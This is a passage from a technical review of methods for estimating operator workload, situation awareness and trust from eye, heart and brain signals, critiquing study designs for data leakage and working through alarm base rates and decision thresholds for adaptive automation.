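Estimates from face and eye movement beat those from task performance by 30 percentage points in the random split, but were 8 points worse for new people. A designer who looked only at the random split would choose the wrong input for operators without personal training data.

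The early blocks lasted two minutes per level and the later ones eight, apparently on the same day. Each classifier in that test learned from only a few windows of one person's data, which may be why these classifiers did worse than the cross-participant ones. Lack of data doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because classifiers trained on two windows per level from the long blocks reached 49.5%.

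### How overlapping windows inflate a score

Sale and colleagues used 60-second windows and started a new one every 30 seconds. An eight-minute block therefore gives 15 windows, and each shares half its data with each neighbouring window. If 80% of windows are chosen at random for training, a test window with two neighbours has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of them in the training data and a 64% chance of having both. When both are included, every second of the test window also appears in the training data. The classifier can then score well by matching the test window to the training windows that overlap it.

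Removing the overlap would not solve the problem, because each difficulty level filled one continuous block. If a student leaned back during the hard block, a model could identify that block from head position rather than workload. Developers can prevent this by recording each level in several separate blocks and using each block only for training or only for testing.

In an aviation-like experiment, Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025), in *One size does not fit all*, recorded the pupils and heartbeats of three people, including members of the research team, for 6.8 to 10.8 hours each. The participants worked through five-minute trials at ten levels of demand. A support vector machine estimated the level of demand from 12.3-second windows of the recordings, which the researchers split 80:20 into training and test sets. Each trial yields at least 24 windows, so nearly every trial probably supplied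 both training and test data.

The classifier picked the correct workload level in 47% of windows, against 10% by chance. If it had been responding to workload, it should have confused level 5 with levels 4 and 6 more often than with level 10. But only about 17% of its errors fell on a neighbouring level, compared with the roughly 20% expected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong levels. It may instead have learned to recognise particular trials or recording sessions. Putting each trial entirely in either the training data or the test data would show whether it had.

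The highest recent scores come from Lu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *EveLoad*. They filmed 20 people with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel with microsecond timing instead of taking full pictures. Participants followed a target around a screen while doing no memory task, spotting the letter H, or comparing each letter with the one before. Each version came at a slow and a fast pace, making six conditions. A neural network identified the condition with 96.4% accuracy when trained separately for each person and 96.1% when trained on everyone's pooled data, compared with 17% by chance.

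Lu and colleagues made the targets cover the same 190 points in every condition, so the network could not identify the condition from where people looked. However, each condition was a single sequence of 200 targets, and they assigned individual targets to training and testing at random, so a test target would usually come seconds before or after a training target from the same sequence. They also suggest that the similar pooled score shows a pattern that is stable across people, but all 20 people were in the pooled training data, so the network could have learned a different pattern for each person.

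Overlapping windows also make results look more certain than they are, because hundreds of windows from one person are not hundreds of independent observations. Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *REVELIO*, therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling people, keeping each person's windows together.

### Recent results, sorted by test

Oppelt and colleagues combined recordings from 83 people who did n-back tasks, drove in a simulator or played two video games. They estimated whether task difficulty was low or high, and never put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested signals from wearable sensors in 21 people and separated stressful from less stressful conditions. Lu and colleagues also list a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues of people operating a machine tool in mixed reality, and a 2026 driving study by Shao and colleagues.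 Both studies used an 80:20 split, which may have put the same people in the training and test sets.

The table groups the results by test. Several have different numbers of classes, so each score should be compared with its own chance level.

| Test | Study | People | Signals | Classes (chance) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, everyone pooled | Lu and colleagues | 20 | Eyes, event camera | 6 (17%) | 96% |
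| Random split, everyone pooled | Sale and colleagues | 72 | Face and eyes, webcam | 3 (33%) | 85% |
| Random split, everyone pooled | Vogl and colleagues | 3 | Pupil, heart | 10 (10%) | 47% |
| 80:20 split, separation of people unclear | Hou and colleagues | 20 | Head, eyes, hands | 3 (33%) | 96% |
| 80:20 split, separation of people unclear | Shao and colleagues | 26 | Eyes, body, driving | 2 (50%) | 88% |
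| Random split within one person | Lu and colleagues | 20 | Eyes, event camera | 6 (17%) | 96% |
| Random split within one person | Vogl and colleagues | 3 | Pupil, heart | 10 (10%) | 55–56% |
| Later block, same person | Sale and colleagues | 72 | Face and eyes, webcam | 3 (33%) | 37% |
| New person | Oppelt and colleagues | 83 | Eyes, heart, skin, muscle, breathing | 2 (50%) | 74–76% |
| New person | *Synheart Capacity* | 21 | Wearable sensors | 2 (50%) | 70% |
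| New person | Szczepaniak and colleagues | 74 | Eyes and body | 3 (33%) | 52% |
| New person | Sale and colleagues | 72 | Face and eyes, webcam | 3 (33%) | 43% |
| New person, partly new task, live | Szczepaniak and colleagues | 74 in training | Eyes and body | 3 (33%) | 37% |

Some scores for new people are higher. Lu and colleagues list a 2024 study by Miles and colleagues in which a network reached 87.5% with two classes and 75 people. The participants were tracking something on a screen, so eye movements that followed the task itself may have raised the score. Wibirama and colleagues (2026) reached 97.7% with two classes and 40 online shoppers, in what Lu and colleagues call a "participant walk-forward" test. If that means testing on people whose data were not used in training, the score is far above the other results for new people.

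Scores also vary widely between new people, which an average does not show. In *Synheart Capacity*, the score was 98% for one person and 51% for another, which is no better than guessing. An employer who installed such a system in a control room would not know in advance which operators it would work for.

Accuracy can also mislead when one state is more common than the other. Vogl and colleagues' classifier distinguished low from high self-rated workload with 80.4% accuracy. But people had rated their workload as low in 71% of the windows, so always answering "low" would have been 71% accurate. The classifier detected only 44% of the high-workload windows. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this imbalance by averaging the accuracy for each state. It was about 70% for the classifier, compared with 50% for always answering "low".

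In Oppelt and colleagues' data, eye tracking alone reached an AUC of 0.83 for new people, compared with 0.74 for facial expressions and 0.62 for the heart, skin and other body signals. The best combination reached 0.87. The eye tracker would therefore be the first sensor to install for an operator at a console.

### A new day and the cost of personal calibration

Researchers have tested classifiers on new days much less often than on new people. Kulkarni and Kuber found that generalisation between sessions was missing from the 27 adaptive systems they reviewed. Vogl and colleagues recorded people in separate sessions of 70 to 90 minutes, so their data could support a test between sessions, but a random split mixes the sessions.

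The weekly changes that Mark and colleagues found are a good reason to expect errors. Suppose an operator's pupils average 4.0 mm on Monday, and the system reports overload at 4.3 mm. A burst of radar images that widens the pupils by 0.3 mm triggers a report. On Tuesday, after a poor night's sleep, the pupils average 3.8 mm, so the same response takes them only to 4.1 mm and the system misses the overload.

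Recording a new baseline every day would correct that error without any labeled data. Oppelt and colleagues did something similar by scaling each person's signals with that person's average and spread over the whole task, which is impossible in live use. When they instead scaled each 40-second window by its own values, the AUC for new people fell only from 0.83 to 0.81.

When people respond to load in different ways, a new baseline does not help, and the classifier needs labelled data from the operator. Sale and colleagues trained personal classifiers on increasing numbers of windows. Classifiers using face and eye movement reached 49.5% accuracy with two windows per difficulty level and 73% with eleven, and accuracy was still rising. Those using task performance levelled off at about 50%. Even with eleven windows, accuracy ranged from 23% to 98% between people.

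Eleven half-overlapping windows cover about six minutes if they are consecutive, so calibration at three levels would take around 18 minutes per person. It would also have to include a period of real overload. The improvement may be partly artificial, because the training and test windows came from the same blocks, and using more training windows makes an overlap with a test window more likely.

Calibration data also have to come from the work itself. Adding the two-minute practice blocks to the personal training data lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. A few minutes of simplified exercises at the start of a shift may therefore be a poor substitute for recording the supervisor of the four aircraft during busy and quiet periods on the job.

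Vogl and colleagues collected much more data per person. Their personal classifiers identified the correct level out of ten in 55–56% of windows, compared with 47% for the classifier trained on all three people together. Keeping only the ten most useful features for each person raised the personal classifiers' accuracy to 62–70%. But they chose those features based on the first classifiers' performance, so the later scores may overstate accuracy on new data.

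### A new task

A classifier can fail on a new task because it has learned what people do in the old one. In Sale and colleagues' experiment, participants in harder conditions had to answer more radio calls aloud and press more keys, which meant looking down at the keyboard. Their mouths opened wider and their eyes moved down more as the load rose. Both changes help identify the difficulty level in that experiment, but they would be of little use for a supervisor who approves radar images in silence.

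Oppelt and colleagues tried to remove some of these shortcuts. As the low-load baseline for each video game, participants watched a recording of the game while pressing buttons at random. If they had rested instead, a network could have learned to detect hand movement rather than workload. The researchers also used two games with different demands. In one, players cook meals against the clock and later switch between two cooks. In the other, they fly a broom through rings.

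A network trained on all the tasks also gave reliable probabilities for new people doing those tasks. When Oppelt and colleagues left the target task out of training, the classifier's performance collapsed in some applications. These failures matter more to a designer than the average score, because the training results don't show which new tasks will cause them.

The network in Szczepaniak and colleagues' game also did worse in live use, where part of the task was new, although other differences between the two tests may explain some of the drop. Designers can limit this risk by including recordings from the actual console in the training data, even if most of the data come from other tasks.

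### Can the signals warn ahead of time?

All 27 systems that Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed responded to a state after it had begun. Forecasting the state would give the system time to take over the fault messages before the operator missed one.

*Signals of Success and Struggle* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signals from an easy period predict results in a harder one. Thirty-five people who had never played the card game *Slay the Spire* each played one run, with up to 25 minutes of ordinary battles followed by a fight of up to 15 minutes against a much stronger opponent. Nineteen won and 16 lost. A classifier trained on the other 34 people predicted each person's result from their eye movements and heartbeats during the ordinary battles.

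The classifier that combined eye and heart data was right for 30 of the 35 people, a balanced accuracy of 0.86. The classifier that used only eye data was right for 29, and the one that used only heart data had a balanced accuracy of 0.70.

One reason to expect a lower score in a new group of players is that Cao and colleagues appear to have chosen 12 of 35 features by comparing winners with losers across all players, including those later used for testing. A feature that differed between the two groups by chance would then seem to predict the result in those same players. Sale and colleagues skipped feature selection in their cross-participant test to avoid this problem.

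The feature scaling may also have leaked information. Cao and colleagues scaled each player's features by that player's average over all windows. It is unclear from the description whether those windows included the final fight. If they did, the early features already contained information from the period they were meant to predict.

The forecast may also depend more on the state of the game than on the state of the player. When Cao and colleagues removed the features recording where on the screen people looked, balanced accuracy fell to 0.40, below chance. Removing pupil size made no difference. Winners looked more at their potions, items that players collect and use in battle. A player with more potions has more reason to look at them and a better chance of winning. The study compared eye data with heart data, but a useful comparison would be a forecast based on the player's remaining health,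 cards and potions.

This forecast is also a single prediction for each person, made after many minutes of play, so it may help identify who will struggle but not when. The supervisor of the four aircraft would need a forecast for the next minute or two. Cao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Heard and colleagues that comes closer to meeting that need. It estimated workload from several body signals during supervisory control and used the estimates to forecast performance up to several minutes ahead. Such a system should be judged by whether its forecast improves on one made from data already in the console, such as the number of aircraft about to reach a target.

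### When does 80% mean 80%?

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the state occurs. For example, workload should be high in about 80% of the windows to which it gives an 80% chance of high workload. This is different from calibrating a classifier for one person, although poor data from that person can spoil both.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Developers sort the windows into groups with similar probabilities, find the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

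ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|.

Here n_b is the number of windows in group b, N is the total number of windows, p_b is the average predicted probability of high workload in the group, and f_b is the share of the group's windows in which workload was actually high. The table shows an invented example with 400 windows.

| Probability given | Windows | Workload really high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
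| 90% | 100 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points |
| 20% | 200 | 15% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.75 percentage points. The average doesn't show that the error is largest for the most confident estimates, which are the most likely to cause the system to act.

A classifier can have a high AUC and poor calibration, because the AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Oppelt and colleagues note that the ECE also depends on how many groups developers use and how much data they have. They therefore added the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the classifier gives a 90% chance of high workload, the squared difference is 0.01 when workload is high and 0.81 when it is not. Lower scores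 are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

When high workload is rarer on shift than it was in training, a classifier's estimates of the probability of high workload are too high. Suppose a classifier trained on equal amounts of low and high load gives an 85% chance of high workload, which is odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. If high workload fills only 5% of a real shift, the odds before looking at any signal are 5 to 95 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 5.7 × 5/95, or about 0.3 to 1, which is a probability of 23%.

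### Why most alarms can be false

The same arithmetic applies to a system that only raises alarms. Suppose the operator is overloaded in 5% of windows and the classifier is right 85% of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded. With one estimate every ten seconds, 2,000 windows cover about five and a half hours.

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
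| Alarms | 85 | 285 | 370 |

Only 85 of the 370 alarms (about 23%) are true, and the operator would get more than one alarm a minute. A system that never raised an alarm would be right in 95% of windows, so it would have a higher overall accuracy than this classifier.

The 85% accuracy in this example is optimistic for a new operator. If accuracy were 75% in both states, close to Oppelt and colleagues' result for new people, there would be 75 true alarms and 475 false ones, so only about 14% of alarms would be true.

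Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cases of overload. If the classifier detected every overloaded window but gave false alarms in 15% of the others, 26% of its alarms would be true. If it detected 85% of overloaded windows but gave false alarms in only 1% of the others, 82% would be true. Developers who report only accuracy leave out the false-alarm rate during ordinary work, which matters most here.

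A system can also check for overload only when it is plausible. Suppose it uses the classifier only when at least two radar images are waiting, and the operator is overloaded in 40% of those windows. With the original 85% accuracy in both states, about 79% of the remaining alarms would be true. However, the system would miss overload from causes the console does not record, such as a difficult phone call.

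## Can situation awareness and trust be estimated too?

Even an accurate workload estimate would not show why an operator is calm. The supervisor of the four aircraft may have a resting heart rate and normal pupils because everything is under control, because they have not noticed a fuel leak on the third aircraft, or because they trust the target-marking software so much that they approve its images without checking. A system that responds only to workload would treat these cases alike, and might give an unaware operator more to do.

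*Trust* here means a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would leave them worse off. The right amount of trust depends on how reliable the system is, so more trust is not always better. A system that estimates trust therefore also needs an estimate of its own reliability.

Researchers have tried to estimate situation awareness in two ways. One compares where the operator has looked with what has since changed on the display. The other trains a model to predict test or questionnaire scores from body signals or from actions at the console. Trust is an attitude towards the system rather than knowledge of a display, so researchers mainly use trained models to estimate it.

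### Comparing what the operator saw with what has changed

Average gaze statistics are a poor guide to awareness at a given moment. A pilot can look at the altitude display often enough over a whole flight and still miss one important change. Schwerd and Schulte (2021), in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, therefore combined gaze with the state of the aircraft. For each item, their software stores the value on display when the pilot last fixated on it, c_p, and compares it with the current value, c_s. The result is the *awareness deviation*:

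AD = 1 − e^(−|c_s − c_p| / c_n).

Here the designer sets c_n to a difference large enough to matter for the task. The deviation is 0 if the last value seen is still correct, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows. For an on/off item, such as a warning light, the difference is either 0 or 1.

Suppose the third aircraft's fuel gauge read 60% when the supervisor last looked at it, and the designer has set c_n to 20 percentage points.

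| Fuel now | Difference from last value seen | Awareness deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 50% | 10 points | 0.39 |
| 40% | 20 points | 0.63 |
| 20% | 40 points | 0.86 |

The system gives an alert if the deviation stays above 0.6 for a set number of seconds. In this example, the deviation passes 0.6 when the fuel falls below about 42%. One look at the gauge resets the deviation to 0.

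This method needs no labelled training data and no baseline for the operator's pupils or heart. It also identifies which item the operator has missed, which a pupil measurement cannot do. But it assumes that people never forget, so a gauge the supervisor read an hour ago counts as known if its value is the same now. It also doesn't account for expectations. A pilot who has just started a climb knows that the altitude is rising, but the deviation grows anyway until they look.

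### An alerting experiment with ten pilots

Schwerd and Schulte tested the alerts in a fast-jet simulator with ten pilots, whose experience ranged from 500 to 29,000 flight hours. The pilots steered by hand along a route while holding a set altitude and speed. Simulated gusts pushed the altitude or speed off target about 3.5 times a minute, and because visibility was poor, pilots could notice this only on the displays. They also had to respond to messages and to two aircraft warnings. Each pilot flew half an hour without alerts, then half an hour with them. A computer voice spoke each alert as a single word, such as "altitude".

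The table shows the settings and the average time between a change and the pilot's first look at the relevant display.

| Item | c_n | Alert delay | First look without alerts | First look with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 200 feet | 2 s | 0.93 s | 0.83 s |
| Speed | 30 knots | 2 s | 1.25 s | 1.09 s |
| Route | 3,000 m | 3 s | 1.01 s | 1.70 s |
| Warning | 1 (on/off) | 5 s | 3.96 s | 1.23 s |
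| Message | 1 (on/off) | 5 s | 7.93 s | 3.18 s |

The pilots' speed errors fell significantly with the alerts. Altitude errors also fell and route errors rose, but neither change was significant. In the three tracking tasks, pilots typically looked at the display before an alert could sound, so the alerts could only shorten the occasional long lapses. Detection times for altitude and speed varied significantly less with the alerts. The large improvements for warnings and messages came mainly from a few extreme delays in the first flight, which had only 20 warnings across all the pilots.

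The order of the flights is the main weakness, because practice could explain part of every gain. The first flight also had no assistance, so the experiment cannot show that tracking the pilot's gaze works better than a simple alarm that sounds whenever the altitude leaves its limits.

The measure's correlation with performance is also weaker evidence than it appears. In the flights without alerts, pilots with a higher average deviation made larger errors, with correlations of 0.88 for altitude, 0.75 for speed and 0.65 for the route. But some of this correlation is built in, because a gust that pushes the aircraft 300 feet off its altitude raises both the deviation and the error until the pilot looks and corrects it.

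Schwerd and Schulte suggest that the other alerts distracted pilots from the route, or that pilots stopped trusting the route alert because it often sounded when they had made no error. The settings may explain these false alerts. The setting in metres suggests that the software compared the aircraft's current position with the last position the pilot had seen. If so, an aircraft flying at 300 knots would trigger an alert after about 19 seconds without a look at the map, even if it was exactly on course, because it covers 3,000 metres in that time.

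Most pilots found the alerts helpful but rated them low on trust and transparency. Nobody had told the pilots how the system worked, and some lost trust after a few alerts sounded while they were within their limits. The alerts also seemed to add stress for pilots who already had a high workload.

In a later project, *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte interviewed eight fighter pilots about which information they need for which decision. To protect situation awareness, they then built 12 kinds of message and map marking, which three pilots tried in simulated missions. The pilots rated these aids positively in realistic missions. But when a pilot concentrated on one demanding task, the unwatched displays went out of date and the system produced more messages, which the pilots often ignored. In a few situations, pilots also stopped watching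 a display because they relied on the messages.

### Looking is not understanding

The awareness deviation treats a fixation as proof that the pilot has taken in the displayed value. But people can look at something and fail to notice it, and they can notice a red light or hear a message without looking. The eye tracker may also assign a fixation to the wrong display. Its average error in the alerting experiment was about one degree, or 1.3 cm on a screen 70 cm away. This error mattered little in the simulator because the displays were far apart, but real cockpits have instruments side by side and combine several kinds of information on one map.

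Perceiving a value is also only the first part of situation awareness. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, wrote 91 yes-or-no questions that test perception, comprehension and projection separately. In their flight-like task, people switch pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level. A perception question might ask whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension question might ask whether the fuel in a tank is rising, which depends on every pump connected to it. A projection question might ask whether the tank will fall below its limit within 30 seconds. Gaze data can show at most that the person looked at each pump.

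Schwerd and Schulte's fighter version goes slightly further by linking items in a network, so it treats a pilot who has seen the positions of two aircraft as knowing the distance between them. But seeing both positions only shows that the pilot could have worked out the distance.

### Predicting awareness from body signals

Smith and colleagues tested whether body signals could predict the answers to such questions. Thirty-one people did the task for 24 minutes while wearing sensors for the heart, skin, breathing, eyes, brain activity (EEG) and the brain's oxygen supply (fNIRS). Every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, the task stopped, the display went blank and the person answered 18 questions, six for each part of awareness.

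The researchers measured the models' success with Q², calculated on scores that they had not used to build the model:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. Worse models have negative scores.

| Part of awareness | All features in one model | One model per sensor, then combined | EEG and eye tracking, combined |
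|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A Q² of 0.36 means that the typical (root-mean-square) error is only 20% smaller than if the model always predicted the average. Smith and colleagues write that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for live use. The Q² for comprehension rose from 0.00 to 0.29 when they combined the same sensors differently, so it is too early to say which part of awareness is hardest to predict.

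The questions themselves add noise. Someone who guessed every answer would get three out of six right on average, and the actual average was 4.87, which leaves a narrow range for distinguishing people who know the answers from people who guess. To reduce the noise, the researchers averaged each score with the ones before and after it.

As a check, they shuffled the awareness scores 50 times and built new models each time. None did as well as the real models, so the signals contain information about the scores. However, every participant's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and neighbouring averaged scores shared two of their three trials. A model could therefore have done well by recognising people who usually answer correctly, without detecting when they lose track. Shuffling cannot rule this out, because it also breaks the link between people and their usual scores. The results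 also do not show how well the models would work for a new operator.

### Trust, workload and awareness in one task

Studies that measure only one state can attribute a signal to the wrong state. Buchner (2022), in *Multimodal Feature Selection to Unobtrusively Model Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, points out that an apparent link between heart rate and awareness may come from workload if the experiment changed both but measured only awareness. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because an operator who accepts every recommendation may trust the software or may be too busy to check it.

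*Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (Richardson et al., 2025) measured all three states in the same task. Ten people supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft habitat for 15 trials of 50 to 95 seconds. When a fault occurred, an autonomous system recommended a remedy, and in four trials its advice was wrong. The participants wore heart, breathing and skin sensors and eye-tracking glasses, and filled in a questionnaire on each state after every trial.

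The models in the table used only features that software could compute during the task, and no background information about the person. *Adjusted R²* measures how closely a model fits the data used to build it, with a penalty for each predictor. Q² measures how well the model predicts each person's scores when its weights are recalculated from the other nine people.

| State | Range of the questionnaire | Adjusted R² | Q² for left-out people |
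|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 12 to 84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Workload | 1 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Situation awareness | −14 to 46 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Using only live features lowered adjusted R² by no more than 0.05. But some features compare the signals with a baseline recorded before each trial, while the person sat still and looked at a cross for 20 seconds. A supervisor on shift could not stop for this every minute or two.

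The questionnaire asks people to rate their own awareness, and a supervisor who has not noticed the fuel leak has no reason to give a low rating. The high score for awareness therefore does not mean that the model detects what people have missed. Smith and colleagues used questions with right and wrong answers, so their model, despite its lower Q², predicts something closer to what an autonomous system needs.

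### Why a close fit says little about prediction

The penalty in adjusted R² depends on the number of predictors in the final model, not the number the researchers tried. Richardson and colleagues started with about 20 basic features and computed 23 versions of each, such as the change from the baseline or the value over the last 20 seconds. This gave them about 460 candidates, before counting products of pairs, for only 149 trials. When they ran their selection procedure on random numbers, it still produced a model with an adjusted R² of 0.153.

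They take this as reassurance, because their real models scored much higher. But unlike random numbers, one person's signals tend to be similar from trial to trial, and each participant's awareness ratings were similar too. A model could therefore fit most of the data by giving each of the ten people roughly the right average.

With only ten people, a correlation this strong can easily arise by chance when many features are tested. If a feature has no real connection to awareness, there is still about a 0.5% chance that its ten personal averages correlate with the ten average awareness ratings at 0.8 or more, in either direction. Among 460 independent features with no such connection, two or three would reach that level.

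Leaving out one person at a time should expose such coincidences, but Richardson and colleagues did so only after selecting the features on all ten people. They acknowledge this limitation, which the card-game forecast probably shared. It probably inflated their Q² values, but finding out by how much would require repeating the selection for each left-out person.

### Trust from minute to minute

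Trust can change within a few minutes, which a questionnaire at the end of a task would miss. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) therefore asked for a trust rating every 45 seconds. Twelve people checked an autonomous system's judgements about whether satellite images showed troop movements. They worked with four versions of the system on four different days. The versions were right either 67% or 84% of the time and gave either terse or natural-sounding explanations. This produced 2,304 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

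The model combined brain, heart, skin, breathing and eye signals with button clicks and background questionnaires. Its adjusted R² was 0.83, and its Q² was 0.64 on held-out trials. The researchers kept these trials out of both feature selection and fitting, so their test was stricter than the habitat study's in this respect. The typical error was 0.13.

However, the researchers held out one trial of six for each person and day, so the models had learned from five trials with the same person and the same version of the system. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, which would make their held-out trials easy to predict. The models used 320 predictors on average, and the candidate predictors included 25 background features, enough to tell twelve people apart. The candidates also included people's ratings, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system, which a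 live system would not have during the trial. Rindfuss and colleagues leave testing on new people to future work.

*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, August 2026) used a similar satellite task to estimate trust from EEG alone. Ten people rated their trust every 30 seconds. The ratings moved across 0.76 of the scale in one example trial and stayed within 0.15 in another. The model assumes that each trust state develops from the one before, and its estimates correlated more closely with the ratings than those of a model that treated every moment separately. But the researchers again trained and tested the model on the same people. They also used later EEG readings to refine earlier estimates, so the reported scores do not show how well the model would work live.

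### What the console can add

Button presses may be more useful than body signals for estimating these states. In *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Huertas (2025) used data from 24 people doing the habitat task to estimate the three states from the system's mode, the number of faults and the operator's actions, such as switching between screens or rejecting advice. Huertas chose these inputs after Rote and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier comparison that predictions for new people were most accurate without eye tracking or background information. To test the models, Huertas repeatedly selected 17 people for training and used the other seven for testing.

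The average error for trust was 8.75 points on the 12-to-84 scale, compared with 18.19 for always guessing the middle of the scale. That baseline is easy to beat, though, because people in this task tend to report high awareness and fairly low workload. The average rating in the training data would be a fairer baseline.

Huertas also examined how much the system could change these states by varying how much it decided by itself and how much it explained. According to the models, switching between these modes would change trust by at most 0.7 points on the 72-point range and awareness by about 1.1 points on a 60-point range. Even a perfect estimate of trust would be of little use to this system, because switching modes would barely change trust.

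## When should the autonomous system act on an estimate?

An estimate of operator state is useful only if the system can do something that helps. For the supervisor of the four aircraft, the system could take over the fault messages. Before it does, its designers need answers to three separate questions: whether the operator is overloaded, whether the overload will lead to harm, and whether taking over the messages would prevent that harm.

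An overloaded operator may not benefit from a particular aid. The operator may still catch every fault by trying harder for two minutes, or the overload may cause harm that the aid cannot prevent, such as a misjudged radar image. Tests of classifiers deal only with whether the operator is overloaded, not with whether the aid would help.

### A rule for acting

Let p be the probability that the operator is overloaded, B the benefit of aid to an overloaded operator, and C the cost of aid to an operator who does not need it. The expected gain from acting is

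pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

The answers to the other two questions go into B. Suppose an overloaded operator misses something important in 30% of busy periods, taking over the fault messages prevents half of these misses, and one miss does 20 times as much harm as one needless takeover. If C is 1, then B = 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3, and the limit is 1 / (3 + 1) = 25%. If the takeover prevented only one miss in six, B would fall to 1 and the limit would rise to 50% with the same classifier.

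The harm from needless aid is harder to quantify. The operator loses track of the faults, has to check what the system did with them, and gets less practice at handling them. But any limit implies a judgment about how large this harm is. A designer who chooses 60% because it seems cautious is treating needless aid as one and a half times as harmful as needed aid is helpful.

### One alarm or two?

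When overload occurs in 5% of windows and the classifier is right 85% of the time, only about 23% of alarms are correct, just under the 25% limit for acting. Over 2,000 windows, the system would raise 85 correct alarms and 285 false ones. If acting on a correct alarm has a benefit of 3 and acting on a false one has a harm of 1, acting on every alarm would bring a total benefit of 255 and a total harm of 285, so the operator would be slightly better off without the system.

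A second alarm changes this if it is independent of the first. Each alarm multiplies the odds of overload by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053 to 1. One alarm raises them to 0.30 to 1, and two raise them to 1.69 to 1, a probability of about 63%. If every window came with two independent estimates, both would raise an alarm in about 72 overloaded windows and 43 others. Acting only on these double alarms would bring a net gain of about 174, but the system would miss 28 of the 100 overloaded windows. Help would also come later if the estimates came one after the other.

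Successive alarms from overlapping windows are not independent. Russell's five-second windows each shared four seconds with the one before, so a startling noise that caused one false alarm would probably cause the next one too. Suppose a false alarm repeats in the next window 60% of the time and a true alarm 95% of the time. Of the 370 alarms, about 81 true ones and 171 false ones would then repeat, so only 32% of repeated alarms would indicate overload. Waiting for windows that don't overlap helps unless the cause lasts, as a change in room lighting does. A count of waiting radar images is a better second source because noise and light do not affect it.

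### Milder and stronger adaptations

The system can respond to an estimate without taking over a task. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) observe that earlier accounts of adaptive systems concentrated on who does which task, but a system can also change how much detail it shows or speak a message instead of displaying it. The table orders the options by how easily the system can undo them.

| Adaptation | Example | What undoing it takes |
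|---|---|---|
| Timing of messages | Hold back a routine status report until the radar images are done | Show the report |
| Display | Dim the aircraft that have no images waiting | Restore the display, after which the operator has to look around again |
| Advice | Mark likely targets on an image | Remove the marks, though the operator may already have accepted a wrong one |
| Task sharing | Take over the fault messages | Hand them back and explain what happened in the meantime |
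| Level of autonomy | Let the aircraft approve targets themselves | Often impossible once an aircraft has acted |

The stronger adaptations can bring larger benefits, but they usually cost more when the system applies them by mistake. With invented values of B and C for three of them, the decision rule gives these expected gains:

| Action | B | C | Limit | Gain at 23% | Gain at 63% | Gain at 90% |
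|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a status report | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Take over the fault messages | 3 | 1 | 25% | −0.1 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Let the aircraft approve targets | 5 | 10 | 67% | −6.6 | −0.6 | +3.5 |

After a single alarm, at 23%, the system should hold back the status report but not take over the fault messages. At 63% it should take over the messages. Having the option to hold back the report raises the threshold for taking over the messages from 25%, where doing so becomes better than doing nothing, to 32%, where it becomes better than holding back the report. Letting the aircraft approve targets is the best of the three only above about 82%.

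### Why aid can switch itself off

With a single limit of 60%, estimates of 59, 61, 58 and 62% would switch the aid on twice within four readings. Engineers call this *yo-yoing*. It confuses operators, who have to keep working out whether they or the aid is handling the messages.

Giving each switch its own cost leads to two limits. If every change of hands costs the operator K, the system should start the aid when pB − (1 − p)C is greater than K, and stop it when (1 − p)C − pB is greater than K. This gives

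on above (C + K) / (B + C), off below (C − K) / (B + C).

With B = 3, C = 1 and K = 0.5, the aid starts above 37.5% and stops below 12.5%. Between these limits, it stays on or off as it was. Designers can also require a high estimate to last a few seconds before the aid starts, or require the aid to stay on for at least a minute once it has started. Any delay in starting leaves overloaded operators without help for longer, and a burst of three radar images may be over within half a minute.

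Separate limits for starting and stopping the aid may still fail because the aid changes the estimate that controls it. Suppose the momentary estimate is 70% when the operator handles both the images and the fault messages, and 35% once the system has taken over the messages. The system averages the last 30 seconds, starts the aid at 60% and stops it at 40%. After the aid starts, the average takes about 26 seconds to fall to 40%, and the system returns the messages. The operator is overloaded again, and about 21 seconds later the average is back at 60%. The system would keep taking and returning the messages for as long as the images kept coming.

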